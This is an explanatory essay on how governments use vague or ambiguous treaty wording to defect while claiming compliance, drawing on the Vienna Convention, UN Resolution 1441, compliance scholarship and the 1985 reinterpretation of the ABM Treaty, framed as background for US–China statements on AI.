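# How vague treaty language lets states defect while claiming to comply, and what this means for US–China statements on AI

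## Compliance, defection and unclear words

Agreements between states contain many words whose exact meaning nobody has settled. A government that regrets a concession can sometimes use such a word to take the concession back without leaving the agreement or hiding anything. It picks a reading that permits what the other side thought it had ruled out, acts on that reading, and declares that it is keeping its promise. The best-known example is the 1985 American reinterpretation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, a 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union on missile defenses. The United States or China could try the same with the statements they have made about artificial intelligence.

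In a hypothetical case, two neighbors, Northland and Southland, agree not to build "large" radars near their border. Each had feared that the other would use such radars to guide a missile defense, and each gave up a planned radar. Three years later, Northland builds a medium-sized radar. Because electronics have improved, it does the same job as the large one Northland gave up. Southland protests, and Northland answers that the radar isn't large.

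Northland had other options that didn't depend on unclear wording. It could have cheated secretly by building a large radar under the roof of a fake warehouse, which would have worked only until Southland found out. Or it could have withdrawn openly, by announcing that it was leaving the agreement and then building whatever it liked. Southland would then have lost the agreement's protection, but it would no longer have been bound by the agreement either.

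Northland's case for the medium-sized radar depends on the unclear word "large", and it may have arrived at its reading of that word in either of two ways. Its engineers and lawyers may always have taken "large" to mean the size of the antenna, in which case the two governments never agreed on what they were signing and now honestly disagree. Or its officials may have known what Southland thought it was getting and looked for a reading that would let them have the radar anyway, which is deliberate use of an unclear term. The two cases look almost the same to Southland, which sees the same radar and hears the same justification in both. Most of the evidence that would distinguish them is in Northland's files, but some is visible from outside, such as whether the reading is older than the wish for the radar and whether Northland would accept the same reading if Southland built the same thing.

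A state defects when it takes the benefit of an agreement while doing what the other party made concessions to prevent, whether or not the text clearly forbids it. It breaches the agreement when it violates an obligation under the best legal reading of the text. The radar in the warehouse is both a defection and a breach. Withdrawal is not defection, because Northland stops taking the benefit. The medium-sized radar is a defection, but it may or may not be a breach. It is disputed conduct as long as Northland can plausibly call it compliant and Southland can plausibly call it a breach. Motive plays no part in these definitions, so Northland has defected even if it honestly believes the radar is allowed, because Southland still has to live next to it.

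### Kinds of unclear wording

"Large" is a vague term because some things are clearly large and others clearly are not, with no agreed boundary between them. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart thought that every legal rule is somewhat vague, with a stable core of meaning and a surrounding "penumbra of uncertainty" in which whoever applies the rule has some discretion. Northland's radar fell within that penumbra. *Indeterminacy of International Law?* (Meier, 2021) describes Hart's view as widely held among lawyers, many of whom think a little discretion is desirable because some questions are best settled when they come up.

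An ambiguous term or clause has two or more distinct possible meanings. For example, a ban on "radars and launchers" at any one site could prohibit each of them, or only the two together. Each meaning may be exact, but the parties can finish negotiating with different ones in mind.

A treaty may also be silent on an issue. An agreement about "radars on land" contains no rule about ships, so a government that puts its radar on a ship can point to the gap. But silence does not always mean permission. *Implied Terms in Treaties* (Miles, 2025) gives an example from the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states. Under the Statute, a party may choose a judge if the bench has none of its nationality. Logically, this leaves room for other occasions on which a party might choose a judge, but international lawyers all read "if" as "if and only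 if". Miles is equally wary of the opposite mistake, in which an interpreter fills a silence with a personal idea of what the treaty was for.

An exception can cause trouble even when its words are clear. One example is "except radars for tracking satellites". A radar that can track a satellite may well be able to track a missile, and the government that owns the radar also declares its purpose.

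### How treaty law reads an unclear word

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, sets out the rules for interpreting treaties. Its main articles on interpretation, 31 and 32, also apply to states that haven't joined it, because courts regularly confirm that they reflect customary international law. The US Supreme Court tends to follow principles from its own case law, but Miles notes that these are broadly consistent with the two articles. The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 1947, drafted the rules, and its 1966 commentary is still a good guide to what they are meant to do.

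Article 26 is the shortest of them. A treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith.

Under Article 31's general method, the interpreter, again in good faith, gives the words their ordinary meaning in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the preamble, the annexes and any related agreement that all the parties made when they concluded the treaty. A document that only one party wrote counts as context only if the other parties accepted it as related to the treaty. This is why it matters whether a statement is agreed (a clarification that both parties accept as part of their agreement) or unilateral (one party's declared understanding, which the other has not accepted). If Southland handed over a note at the signing ceremony that defined "large" as "able to guide a missile defense", and Northland filed it without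 accepting it, the note is not context.

Interpreters must also consider any later agreement between the parties about the meaning, and any later practice that shows the parties agree on it. Repeated conduct by one side doesn't meet that test if the other side protests. If the parties intended a word to have a special meaning, it has that meaning.

Under Article 32, negotiating history is a supplementary means of interpretation. An interpreter may use it to confirm a meaning reached under Article 31, or to determine the meaning when Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure or produces a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. The International Law Commission had a practical reason for giving it this secondary role. The commentary to its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) observes that the records of negotiations are often "incomplete or misleading".

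If a treaty has authentic texts in two languages, Northland can't simply choose the one whose word for "large" suits it better. Under Article 33, both texts have equal authority unless the parties agree otherwise, and their terms are presumed to mean the same. If the ordinary rules of interpretation don't resolve a difference, the interpreter adopts the meaning that best reconciles the texts in light of the treaty's object and purpose.

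Text, purpose and practice have no fixed ranking. The Commission wanted interpretation to be a single operation in which everything goes into the "crucible" together, and it admitted that interpretation is partly an art. Northland's best argument is that, in ordinary speech, a medium-sized radar is not a large one. But if the preamble gives the aim as keeping either side from guiding a missile defense from the border, "large" starts to look like shorthand for "powerful enough to guide one", and the new radar falls under the ban. If instead both countries had built radars of this size ever since they signed, and neither had complained, that practice would support Northland's reading.

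### Why "technically compliant" can still be unlawful

A government that calls itself technically compliant usually means that it has done nothing the treaty expressly forbids. Under the Vienna rules, that may not be enough. The commentary to the *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* cites cases in which the Permanent Court of International Justice considered treaty clauses banning discrimination against minorities. The court insisted that discrimination be absent in fact as well as in law. From these cases, the International Law Commission concluded that a state may not evade an obligation by "a merely literal application of the clauses".

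Another of its examples, an arbitration decided in 1910, is more like the radar case. Britain had granted Americans certain fishing rights in Canadian waters but kept the sovereign right to regulate fishing there. Without some limit, Britain could have used regulations to nullify the rights it had granted. The tribunal held that the treaty limited Britain to regulations made in good faith and not in violation of the treaty. Some members of the Commission later wanted to state explicitly a duty to abstain from acts calculated to frustrate a treaty's object and purpose. The Commission left it out because it considered the duty already implied by good faith.

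It also gave the rule that when a treaty is open to two interpretations and only one lets the treaty have appropriate effects, good faith and the treaty's purposes require that one. This rule seems to count against Northland's reading, under which the promise about antennas doesn't protect Southland from what the antennas do.

Northland has a reasonable answer. The same commentary cites a 1950 advisory opinion in which the International Court of Justice refused to use this principle to give peace treaties a meaning contrary to their letter and spirit. The Court stressed that reading a treaty against the clear meaning of its terms is revising it. If the two governments had wanted to ban every capable radar, they could have written that into the treaty. Southland may even have asked for such a ban and failed to get it.

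If the treaty has a preamble like the one above, Southland probably has the better legal case, because the Court's warning applies only to words with a clear meaning, and "large" has none. If the text doesn't state a purpose anywhere, Northland's case is much stronger, and its radar may well be a defection without being a breach.

### When no court decides

An international court could settle this dispute, but only if both states have agreed to let it hear the case. Where they have not, each government interprets its own promise. The Commission described treaty interpretation as part of the everyday work of foreign ministries, each of which works for one of the parties. In 1949 the jurist Hersch Lauterpacht, whom Miles quotes, complained that technical rules of construction were frequently used "in support of opposing contentions". The Vienna Convention cleared away many of those rules, but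 both states can still cite Article 31, Northland leading with ordinary meaning and Southland with purpose.

Meier goes further and argues that rules of interpretation cannot fix meaning at all. He thinks meaning comes from legal practice, which he takes to be the daily work and beliefs of lawyers, judges, academics, diplomats and politicians. Treaty words still have meaning on this view, since nobody in either country thinks that a handheld radar is "large". But it does suggest that a hard case can stay open for as long as the people whose practice would settle it disagree, and between two rivals that may take years.

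Southland has legal options in the meantime. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, a material breach of a bilateral treaty gives the other party grounds to terminate or suspend it. But Southland has to judge for itself whether a material breach has happened, and if it is wrong, its own suspension may be a breach. Waiting is also risky, because under Article 45 a state that knows the facts and carries on as though the treaty still stands can lose the right to end it on that ground. If Southland doesn't protest the radars for years, that may also begin to look like the shared practice that counts in interpreting a treaty under Article 31.

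### Promises that are not treaties

So far Northland and Southland have had a treaty, which the Vienna Convention defines as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. Governments also make political commitments, which are public undertakings between them that are not legally binding. The International Law Commission is still working out the line between the two. In 2026 it provisionally adopted five draft conclusions on "non-legally binding international agreements". Under the definition, such an agreement "as such" creates no rights or obligations under international law and has no other binding legal effects there (reproduced in Santalova, 2026, *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*).

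Whether a text is legally binding depends on what the participants intended. A title such as "memorandum of understanding" doesn't settle it, as Fife (2026) explains in *Statement of the Chair of the Drafting Committee*. Even an express clause that the text is not legally binding is only "normally sufficient", because other provisions, such as those on settling disputes, may contradict it. So each side can read a document's status in its own favor. Fife's committee expects its commentary to discuss what happens when one participant regards a document as non-binding and the other does not. Santalova mentions that the distinction between binding and non-binding texts came up in a recent arbitration between Rwanda and the United Kingdom over their asylum agreement.

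A claim of compliance has different effects under a treaty and under a political commitment. Under a treaty, it is a legal defense. If it fails, Northland has committed a breach, and Southland may gain a right to suspend or terminate the treaty. Northland can also defect from a political commitment, but this breaches no legal obligation, so its claim of compliance serves no legal purpose. The claim's effect then depends on whether Southland, other governments and Northland's own public believe it. If they don't, the penalty is whatever they choose to do in response.

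Whether the duty of good faith applies to such texts is unsettled. Members of the Commission were cautious about that, and about estoppel, the principle that can stop a state from abandoning a position that another state has relied on. Non-binding texts may still have some legal relevance. For example, Fife reports the view that they can count as later practice when interpreting a treaty. But this gives little protection to a country that gave something up. The American and Chinese statements on AI are not treaties, so the practical worry is defection more than legal breach.

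### The five steps

The cases in the later sections can all be followed through five steps, which in the radar story go like this:

1. The text is unclear. Northland and Southland sign a ban on "large" radars and leave the word undefined.
2. One side chooses a reading. Northland settles on the size of the antenna as the test.
3. It acts. Northland builds a medium-sized radar that does a large radar's job.
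4. It claims compliance. Northland tells Southland, and anyone else who asks, that the radar is not large.
5. The other side responds. Southland may protest, build a radar of its own, ask for a definition, leave the agreement or let the matter pass.

The order can vary. A government may announce its interpretation years before acting on it, or build first and offer a legal justification afterwards. This differs from open withdrawal because the government claims to comply, and from secret cheating because it acts in plain view. Where no court has jurisdiction, whether Northland keeps both the radar and the agreement depends largely on the response.

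## Why states sign unclear terms, and when exploiting them pays

Southland could have prevented the quarrel over the medium-sized radar by refusing to sign until Northland agreed to define "large". Governments often sign without such a definition, and many know the risk.

### Reasons for leaving a term open

States sometimes sign unclear terms because they would otherwise reach no agreement. In 1976 Israeli commandos freed hostages at Entebbe airport in Uganda without Uganda's consent, and governments then began negotiating a convention against hostage-taking. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Byers 2004) describes how developed states wanted strict duties of cooperation to protect their nationals, while developing states feared that rescue would become a pretext for invading them. The 1979 convention neither grants nor denies a right to use force to rescue hostages in another country. The negotiators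 left open whether the Entebbe raid was legal, which let them agree on the rest.

In other cases, states sign unclear terms because nobody knows what the technology will look like. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in the much-debated article *On Compliance*, point out that treaty drafters can't foresee many of the situations in which others will apply their words. A general standard may then work better than a detailed rule, if the parties have some confidence in whoever applies it. Detailed rules also create loopholes, because a list of forbidden things suggests that everything else is allowed. If Northland and Southland had banned antennas over 20 meters wide, better electronics would have made the ban useless, and Northland's smaller radar would have been plainly legal.

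A government may also want leeway for itself. A limit precise enough to stop a rival's program will usually stop the government's own program too. That is one reason to resist definitions, as Ronald Reagan's defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, did when he objected to negotiating limits on lasers. A vague limit appeals to a government that expects to make better use of the leeway than its rival.

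Unclear terms also help governments satisfy audiences at home. Byers observes that when negotiators reach a stalemate, an ambiguous text lets every side report a victory. After the Six-Day War of 1967, the UN Security Council adopted a resolution whose English version calls for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The French version refers to *the* occupied territories, which suggests all of them. Some delegations would accept only the French text and others only the English one, so the Council could not have adopted a resolution without the mismatch.

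An open term can still favor one side. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property lets members exclude plants from patents but requires them to protect plant varieties by patents or some other effective system. The parties promised to review the clause after four years. Byers suspects this was a success for the states that wanted plant patents everywhere, because the later talks would start from an agreement whose purpose is to strengthen intellectual property.

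### Resolution 1441

Byers's main case is Resolution 1441, which demanded that Iraq account for its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and cooperate with inspectors. All fifteen members of the Security Council voted for it on 8 November 2002, after negotiating its five pages for eight weeks. Four months later, the United States and Britain invaded Iraq and claimed that the Council had authorized the invasion. France and Russia said it had not.

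The British attorney general's argument began with Resolution 678, in which the Council authorized force in 1990 to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and restore peace in the area. Resolution 687 set the ceasefire terms in 1991 and obliged Iraq to disarm. On the British view, it suspended the authority to use force without ending it, so a material breach of the terms would revive that authority. In Resolution 1441 the Council found Iraq in material breach, gave it "a final opportunity" to comply and warned of "serious consequences". If inspectors reported another failure, the Council would meet to "consider" the situation. The British government stressed the word "consider" because several members had wanted to require the Council to *decide* what to do next, and had failed.

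Opponents of the war replied that the ceasefire had terminated the old authorization, so any new use of force needed a new authorization. Resolution 1441 attaches no legal consequence to a material breach, and it lacks the phrase "use all necessary means", the Council's traditional wording for authorizing force. After the vote, representatives of all the Council's members, including the United States and Britain, had publicly confirmed that the resolution contained no "automaticity" for the use of force.

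Byers thinks both arguments are at least plausible and that the members knew it when they voted. Each got something from the bargain. The British government faced a skeptical public and could now show that the war was not demonstrably illegal. The United States wanted to keep British support. France and Russia won a delay and the return of inspectors. They also feared that the United States would otherwise justify the war as self-defense against a threat that was not yet imminent, which might have weakened the general rules on force and the Council's authority. Syria could placate the United States without visibly giving in.

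Press reports from 2003, which Byers cites, support this. The French ambassador in Washington reportedly urged the Americans to drop their attempt at a second resolution. He warned that going to war after a failed attempt would be clearly illegal, whereas the legality of a war would remain unclear if they never sought the resolution. Byers says the ambiguity "de-legalized" the situation, since the law gave both sides plausible support and left the matter to be settled by politics.

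Byers's evidence that the members intended this is partly circumstantial. Governments that were trying hard to secure or block an authorization accepted a text that supported both arguments. This is good evidence that they noticed the ambiguity, but weaker evidence that they planned it. Byers also doubts that their lawyers were cynical, because lawyers using different methods of interpretation could honestly disagree. Washington and London read resolutions mainly by what the Council was trying to achieve, so they could infer a power to enforce an unmet demand. Many other governments held that a resolution authorizes force only if its words clearly do so.

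If Byers is right, both sides knowingly gambled on the unclear wording of Resolution 1441, and France could hardly claim that the text had fooled it. But the gamble made the Council's members warier. When they adopted two more resolutions on Iraq in 2003, they chose the words with great care, to leave little room for a claim that they had approved the war after the fact.

### When disputed conduct pays

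A government that exploits an unclear term doesn't have to win the legal argument. The British lawyer Sir Arthur Watts, whom Byers quotes, suggested that a state may need only a justification that is "not demonstrably rubbish". A simple model shows why such a weak justification can be valuable.

Suppose that disputed conduct brings Northland a gain, g. Southland observes the conduct with probability d. Having observed it, Southland treats it as a breach with probability c, and then imposes a loss, L, perhaps by building its own radar or suspending the agreement. Northland's expected loss is d × c × L, so the conduct pays if

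g > d × c × L.

An unclear term mainly affects c, because Southland may doubt its own case, or expect its allies to doubt it, and so hesitate to act on what it has seen. The numbers below are only illustrative and use g = 3 and L = 10 throughout.

| Rule and monitoring | d | c | Expected loss | Gain minus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear rule, good monitoring | 0.8 | 0.9 | 7.2 | −4.2 |
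| Vague rule, good monitoring | 0.8 | 0.25 | 2.0 | +1.0 |
| Vague rule, perfect monitoring | 1.0 | 0.25 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| Clear rule, poor monitoring | 0.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | −0.6 |

Northland loses by building the radar under the clear rule and gains by building it under the vague one. Perfect monitoring would raise the expected loss under the vague rule only from 2 to 2.5, still less than the gain of 3, so better monitoring alone would not deter Northland. In this example, the clear rule deters Northland even when monitoring is poor. To deter Northland under the vague rule with d at 0.8, Southland would have to raise c above 0.375 or L above 15.

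Monitoring helps more when the two sides disagree about facts as well as words, because establishing the relevant fact can settle the argument and raise c. But observing the conduct may not reveal that fact. During the Reagan administration, Defense Department lawyers checked each planned missile-defense test against intricate internal rules to ensure that no device under test could work as a "component" of a banned system. Chayes and Chayes report that the rules were classified, and that a device usually passed because of limits on its power or other design features that outsiders couldn't necessarily observe. Soviet observers could have watched every test without learning whether the Americans were right about the devices. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on those terms.

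A state that doesn't know c can try to find out at little risk by taking a small step and watching the reaction. The ABM Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on each country's periphery. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometers from its border, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built one near Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometers from the nearest border. Some observers thought the earlier radars had been a test, though Chayes and Chayes treat this as speculation. They add that the United States "played a similar game" when it put opaque shelters over missile silos during modification work, although it had promised not to use deliberate concealment that impeded verification.

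The model leaves out a good deal. It treats c as fixed, but c depends on a choice Southland makes based on how much retaliation would hurt it and how much it still wants the agreement. Even under a clear rule, a government may choose to overlook a breach. L is also hard for Northland to estimate beforehand, since part of it may come years later, when other governments insist on tighter wording or refuse to sign.

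### The cost of accusing the wrong state

Southland could deter exploitation by alleging breaches more readily. If it raised c from 0.25 to 0.5, the expected loss with d at 0.8 would be 4, and the radar would no longer be worthwhile. But Southland can't see motives, so it would also accuse more states that have done nothing wrong.

Suppose Northland isn't looking for loopholes and values the agreement at 2 a year. If there is a 5 percent chance each year that Southland wrongly punishes it, Northland's average yearly loss is 0.05 × 10, or 0.5, and it will want to stay. At 25 percent the loss rises to 2.5, and Northland would do better to leave. A strict approach to disputed conduct can therefore drive out honest partners, who are the most worth keeping.

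A single mistake can also lead to retaliation year after year. Suppose each side does whatever it believes the other did the year before. In the first year both comply, but Southland mistakes an innocent radar for a breach. It retaliates in the second year, while Northland is still complying. Northland sees an unprovoked breach and retaliates in the third year, just as Southland goes back to complying. Southland then retaliates in the fourth, and so on, although neither set out to cheat. The political scientist Robert Axelrod called this "a long echo of alternating retaliations", and Chayes and Chayes have used the danger as an argument against punishing minor violations. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, a 1996 reply to their work by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, quotes Axelrod's phrase.

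A harsher policy, which game theorists call the grim strategy, is to end cooperation permanently after any violation. It is a strong deterrent if nobody makes a mistake. But with a 5 percent yearly chance of a false accusation, an agreement between two honest states has about a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years. With a 25 percent yearly chance, that drops to about 6 percent. Forgiving some apparent breaches would make the agreement last longer, but it would also lower c, which helps a state that exploits the wording on purpose.

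### Honest confusion or calculation

How forgiving to be when states depart from their agreements depends on why they do it. Chayes and Chayes argue that deliberate violation is rare. They assume that states generally tend to comply, and admit that nobody can prove this statistically, just as their opponents can't prove that states comply only when it suits them. They reason that officials don't have time to keep recalculating whether each treaty is still worth following, so they follow the rule they already have, and a colleague who proposes breaking it openly will find it hard to persuade the others.

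When conduct looks like a violation, Chayes and Chayes would first consider more ordinary causes. The state may lack the money or skill to do what it promised, the changes the treaty requires may take time, or the treaty may be ambiguous. A program usually starts because somebody wants what it will produce, and lawyers work out only later how it fits the treaty. They can reach a reasonable answer that the other side's lawyers just as reasonably reject. During the Cold War, the United States published annual charges that the Soviet Union had violated arms control agreements. Chayes and Chayes consider all of these contestable except the one about the Krasnoyarsk radar. If most disputes are like that, discussing what the words mean makes more sense than imposing penalties.

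Chayes and Chayes accept that states sometimes use unusual readings to evade a rule. In one of their examples, the main postwar trade agreement, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), prohibited import quotas, so the Nixon administration's lawyers devised an arrangement in which Japanese steelmakers "volunteered" to limit their own sales to the United States. This complied with the letter of the rule, but whether it complied with the spirit was open to dispute. In a footnote, Chayes and Chayes concede that good faith and evasion are often both present in practice.

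Downs and colleagues accept that states mostly comply with their agreements, but they argue that this is weak evidence about whether agreements need enforcement, because the promises may have been easy to keep. They give the example of a school board member who concludes that rehearsals are useless because her district's orchestras had to cut them by 75 percent and still make no more mistakes than a neighboring district's. The orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Governments likewise choose what to promise, and they seldom spend years negotiating a promise that they expect everyone to break.

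A treaty's depth is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Many arms control treaties look shallow by that standard. The first US–Soviet limits on offensive missiles largely froze the number of launchers at existing levels, and the next agreement, SALT II, allowed a 40 percent increase in missiles with several independently targeted warheads.

In their model, two countries with tariffs of 100 percent agree to lower them. A 5 percent cut holds if each side would punish a violation for two periods. Deeper cuts require longer punishments because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Even permanent punishment can support a cut of only about 37 percent. Trade history fits this reasonably well. Under GATT, a country that lost a case could block the ruling. When governments agreed on much deeper commitments in the 1990s, they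 also made retaliation automatic unless the members unanimously rejected it.

Ambiguity can't explain every violation either. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s left "naval base" and "fortification" undefined, and Downs and colleagues grant that this caused problems. But the treaty also limited the size of warships, and unclear wording doesn't explain why the Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 percent.

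Their argument has weak points. Measuring a treaty's depth requires guessing what would have happened without it. They also have to explain the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles without any provision for enforcement. They reply that such agreements look deep only by comparison with a Soviet system that is now gone, but that system still existed when the United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1987. And they concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined.

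Both camps cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and tankers discharged from three to more than thirty times the limit. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. The tanks were expensive, yet compliance became almost perfect. Scholars in the Chayes camp point to better transparency. Downs and colleagues reply that ports could now detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day. In the simple model, d, c and L all rose together, because the tanks were easy to see, a ship either had them or didn't, and the penalty was large. We therefore can't tell from this case which mattered most.

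Both accounts are consistent with the same model. If the radar gained Northland only 0.5, the expected loss of 2 under the vague rule would deter it, and the agreement would appear to work without any threats. Most shallow agreements are probably like this, so patiently discussing the wording is a sensible way to handle disputes over them. The warning from Downs and colleagues matters more when a state has given up something it badly wants. Overall compliance rates don't provide much support for either account, because conduct like Northland's is designed not to be counted as a breach. One party could steadily take back what it had conceded while the treaty's recorded compliance remained nearly perfect.

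### Whether states keep precise terms better

Comparing how well states keep precise and vague provisions doesn't reliably show how much difference the wording itself makes, because the same selection problem applies. Governments may write precisely about what they already intend to do and vaguely about what they don't. Precise provisions would then have the better record even if the wording had no effect. Or governments may insist on precision where they trust each other least, which would make precise provisions look less effective than they are. The measurement is also biased, because it is easier to show that a state has exceeded a limit of 100 missiles than that it has failed to exercise "restraint".

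*The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (Linos and Pegram, 2016) identifies an agreement that avoids much of this problem. The Paris Principles of 1991 set out how a country should design a national human rights institution, such as a commission that handles complaints. According to Good Authority, a publication by political scientists, a handful of practitioners drafted them in a couple of days with very little information. In 1993 governments adopted the whole text, without weakening it, in a nonbinding General Assembly resolution. Some of its tasks are firm, and others are flexible.

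Linos and Pegram compared the text with countries' actual institutions, using data on 22 institutional safeguards in 107 countries and case studies. Democracies and authoritarian states both followed the firm terms closely. On tasks that the text specified flexibly, authoritarian states either made no effort or reduced what they did. In these data, specifying a task flexibly had about the same effect as leaving it out, so negotiators who accept a soft version of a clause in the hope of getting part of what they wanted may gain little from it.

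This is the best available evidence that wording itself matters. It comes from a political commitment, so legal force can't explain the result. But the practitioners may have used softer language where they expected resistance. And when a country gives its human rights commission weak powers, no other state loses a military advantage, so the study is weak evidence of how a threatened rival would react.

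A second study, *Convergent Flexibility* (2021), suggests that more precision is not always better. It distinguishes vague terms from general ones, which cover a broad category. A ban on all radars is general, and its limits are fairly clear, unlike those of a ban on "large" radars. The paper argues that vague terms lead interpreters to disagree, but that general terms help them agree when a new technology appears, because most people will accept that a new kind of radar is still a radar.

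To test this, its author ran an experiment with 450 lawyers and advanced law students, recruited through American law schools with a writing contest worth about $25,000 in prizes. Participants read an invented treaty on satellites and wrote a legal brief on whether it restricted a new satellite. Each participant was randomly assigned a specific or an imprecise definition, a satellite in a familiar or an unfamiliar kind of orbit, and a client that was either neutral or a government eager to launch.

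With the specific definition, participants tended to find the familiar satellite restricted and the novel one permitted. The estimated effect of novelty was 4.8 points on a seven-point scale. With the imprecise definition, they tended to restrict both satellites. Working for the eager government made no statistically significant difference to their conclusions, but it led them to write less about the plain meaning of the text and more about the government's credibility.

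These results support the view that a narrow definition can fail as soon as the technology changes. They are much weaker evidence that vague terms are safe. The imprecise version of the treaty combined two general provisions with two vague ones, so no participant saw a rule that was only vague. The contest also rewarded clear and persuasive briefs, and nobody lost a job or a weapons program by giving unwelcome advice. Government lawyers can face more pressure than the participants did. In 1999 the British foreign secretary, Robin Cook, told his American counterpart, Madeleine Albright, that his lawyers had problems with using force over Kosovo without UN endorsement. According to an account that Byers quotes, she suggested that he "get new lawyers", and after Tony Blair pressed the issue, the British government agreed that the law did not require the Security Council's approval.

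## The 1985 reinterpretation of the ABM Treaty

In the 1972 ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed not to defend its whole territory against long-range missiles. Neither would dare to strike first, because it would have no shield against retaliation. In 1983 Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program on lasers, space-based interceptors and other technology that might one day provide such a shield. He promised that the program would comply with the treaty. His National Security Council (NSC) staff later told him in a secret briefing paper that there was a "basic incompatibility" between what the treaty blocked and SDI's purpose. State Department historians have since published the paper with the department's *Minutes of a Meeting* (1987).

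Everyone agreed that SDI scientists could do laboratory research and that nobody could deploy a space-based defense while the treaty was in force. The dispute was over whether engineers could build a working device and test it in space.

### The disputed clauses

Article I forbids each party to defend its national territory with ABM systems or to provide a base for such a defense. Article II defines an ABM system as one that counters strategic ballistic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars (text from the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). Article III bans deployment except at a few permitted sites, and Article IV lets each party develop and test systems at agreed ranges. In Article V, each party promises not to "develop, test, or deploy" ABM systems or components that are sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile on land.

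The negotiators dealt with future technology in a separate clarification, Agreed Statement D. The CIA's *National Security Policy Group Meeting* (1985), which contains White House staff papers for an October 1985 meeting, reproduces the statement in full. Its stated aim is to prevent deployment of ABM systems except as Article III allows. To that end, the parties agree that if someone creates ABM systems "based on other physical principles", with components "capable of substituting for" interceptors, launchers or radars, specific limitations on them "would be subject to discussion" and agreement. The statement doesn't mention development or testing.

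Suppose the United States builds a laser that can destroy a missile in flight and wants to test it in orbit. Article V forbids the test if the laser counts as an ABM system or component under Article II. Otherwise, only Agreed Statement D applies.

### The case for each interpretation

Under the restrictive interpretation, Article II defines an ABM system by its function. The word "currently" marks the list of interceptors, launchers and radars as a description of 1972 technology, so a laser that serves the same function is also an ABM system, and Article V keeps it out of space. Agreed Statement D covers exotic systems at fixed sites on land, which Article V doesn't cover. A party may develop and test these systems at its ranges, but it may not deploy them without a new agreement.

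The best argument for this interpretation is that rejecting it would let each side finish developing a space-based national defense while the treaty banning such defenses was still in force. If Article V covered only 1972 technology, it would ban testing an ordinary interceptor missile in orbit but allow testing a laser that did the same job better.

On the broad interpretation, the list in Article II defines an ABM system, and the word "currently" adds nothing to the definition. The best argument for this reading is that if Articles II and V already covered all future technologies, the negotiators had little reason to write Agreed Statement D, or to describe those technologies in new terms as components "capable of substituting for" the old ones. The statement also assumes that the parties will create such systems, which normally involves developing and testing them.

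The NSC paper describes the practical difference, which is smaller than the public quarrel suggested. In the table, "laser weapon" means a laser that could replace an interceptor missile.

| Activity | Restrictive interpretation | Broad interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a 1972-type interceptor from space | Banned | Banned |
| Testing a laser weapon at a fixed site on a test range | Allowed | Allowed |
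| Testing a laser weapon in space | Banned | Allowed |
| Deploying a laser weapon | Only at a fixed land site, after further agreement | Only after further agreement |

The restrictive interpretation is better on the text alone. It accounts for the word "currently", and it fits both Article I and the opening of Agreed Statement D, which is about preventing deployment. But the broad interpretation is a serious reading of an awkwardly drafted clause, and its defenders also had support from outside the text.

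### October 1985

The broad interpretation appeared after SDI did. In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (McFarlane)* (1985), Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, told the president that it "came to light" while officials were exploring the treaty and its negotiating record to find the limits of the program. Officials wanted more room for the program before they found the reading that gave it to them, though a reading found this way can still be correct.

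McFarlane announced the new position on the television program *Meet the Press* on October 6, 1985. He said the treaty "approved and authorized" research, testing and development involving new physical concepts, and that "only deployment is foreclosed". According to *The Reykjavik Summit* in the Los Angeles Times, the Soviet government answered that a program carried out on those terms would violate the treaty. Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators in 1972, complained that the new interpretation would gut the treaty, and many European members of NATO opposed it.

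Paul Nitze, another of the 1972 negotiators, was now advising Reagan and Secretary of State George Shultz on arms control. The day after the broadcast, he wrote to McFarlane in *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State* that the administration had been giving Congress and its allies the restrictive interpretation until McFarlane's appearance. He called the legal point "ambiguous" and said two groups of lawyers disagreed about it. He also reported that the Soviet and American governments both accepted that "create" can include development and testing, which supports the broad interpretation.

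His main objections were practical. The Pentagon had planned a five-year, $26 billion program of research and testing, all of which would fit within the restrictive interpretation even if Congress funded it in full. The government would therefore start a dispute with Congress, its allies and Moscow over freedom it had no immediate use for.

Nitze also warned about the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, which the United States was calling a violation. Agreed Statement F exempts, without qualification, large radars for tracking objects in space, and the Soviet government relied on that exemption. The American accusation depended on reading the exemption in light of the whole treaty. If American lawyers now read Agreed Statement D by itself, they could hardly object when Soviet lawyers did the same with Agreed Statement F.

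Reagan met his senior advisers on October 11 and the same day issued National Security Decision Directive 192, *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (White House, 1985). In it, he dismissed earlier American claims about advanced technology as "unilateral assertions" that the Soviet Union had resisted and that mainly reflected American hopes. He judged that a broader interpretation was "fully justified" but left SDI as it was. Its designers had accepted a slower, more expensive and less technically certain program to stay within the restrictive interpretation. As long as Congress kept funding the program, they could still reach their goals, and Reagan considered the exact legal boundary "moot". He reserved the right to reconsider after consulting allies, and promised at that point to discuss the matter with Moscow and negotiate as appropriate.

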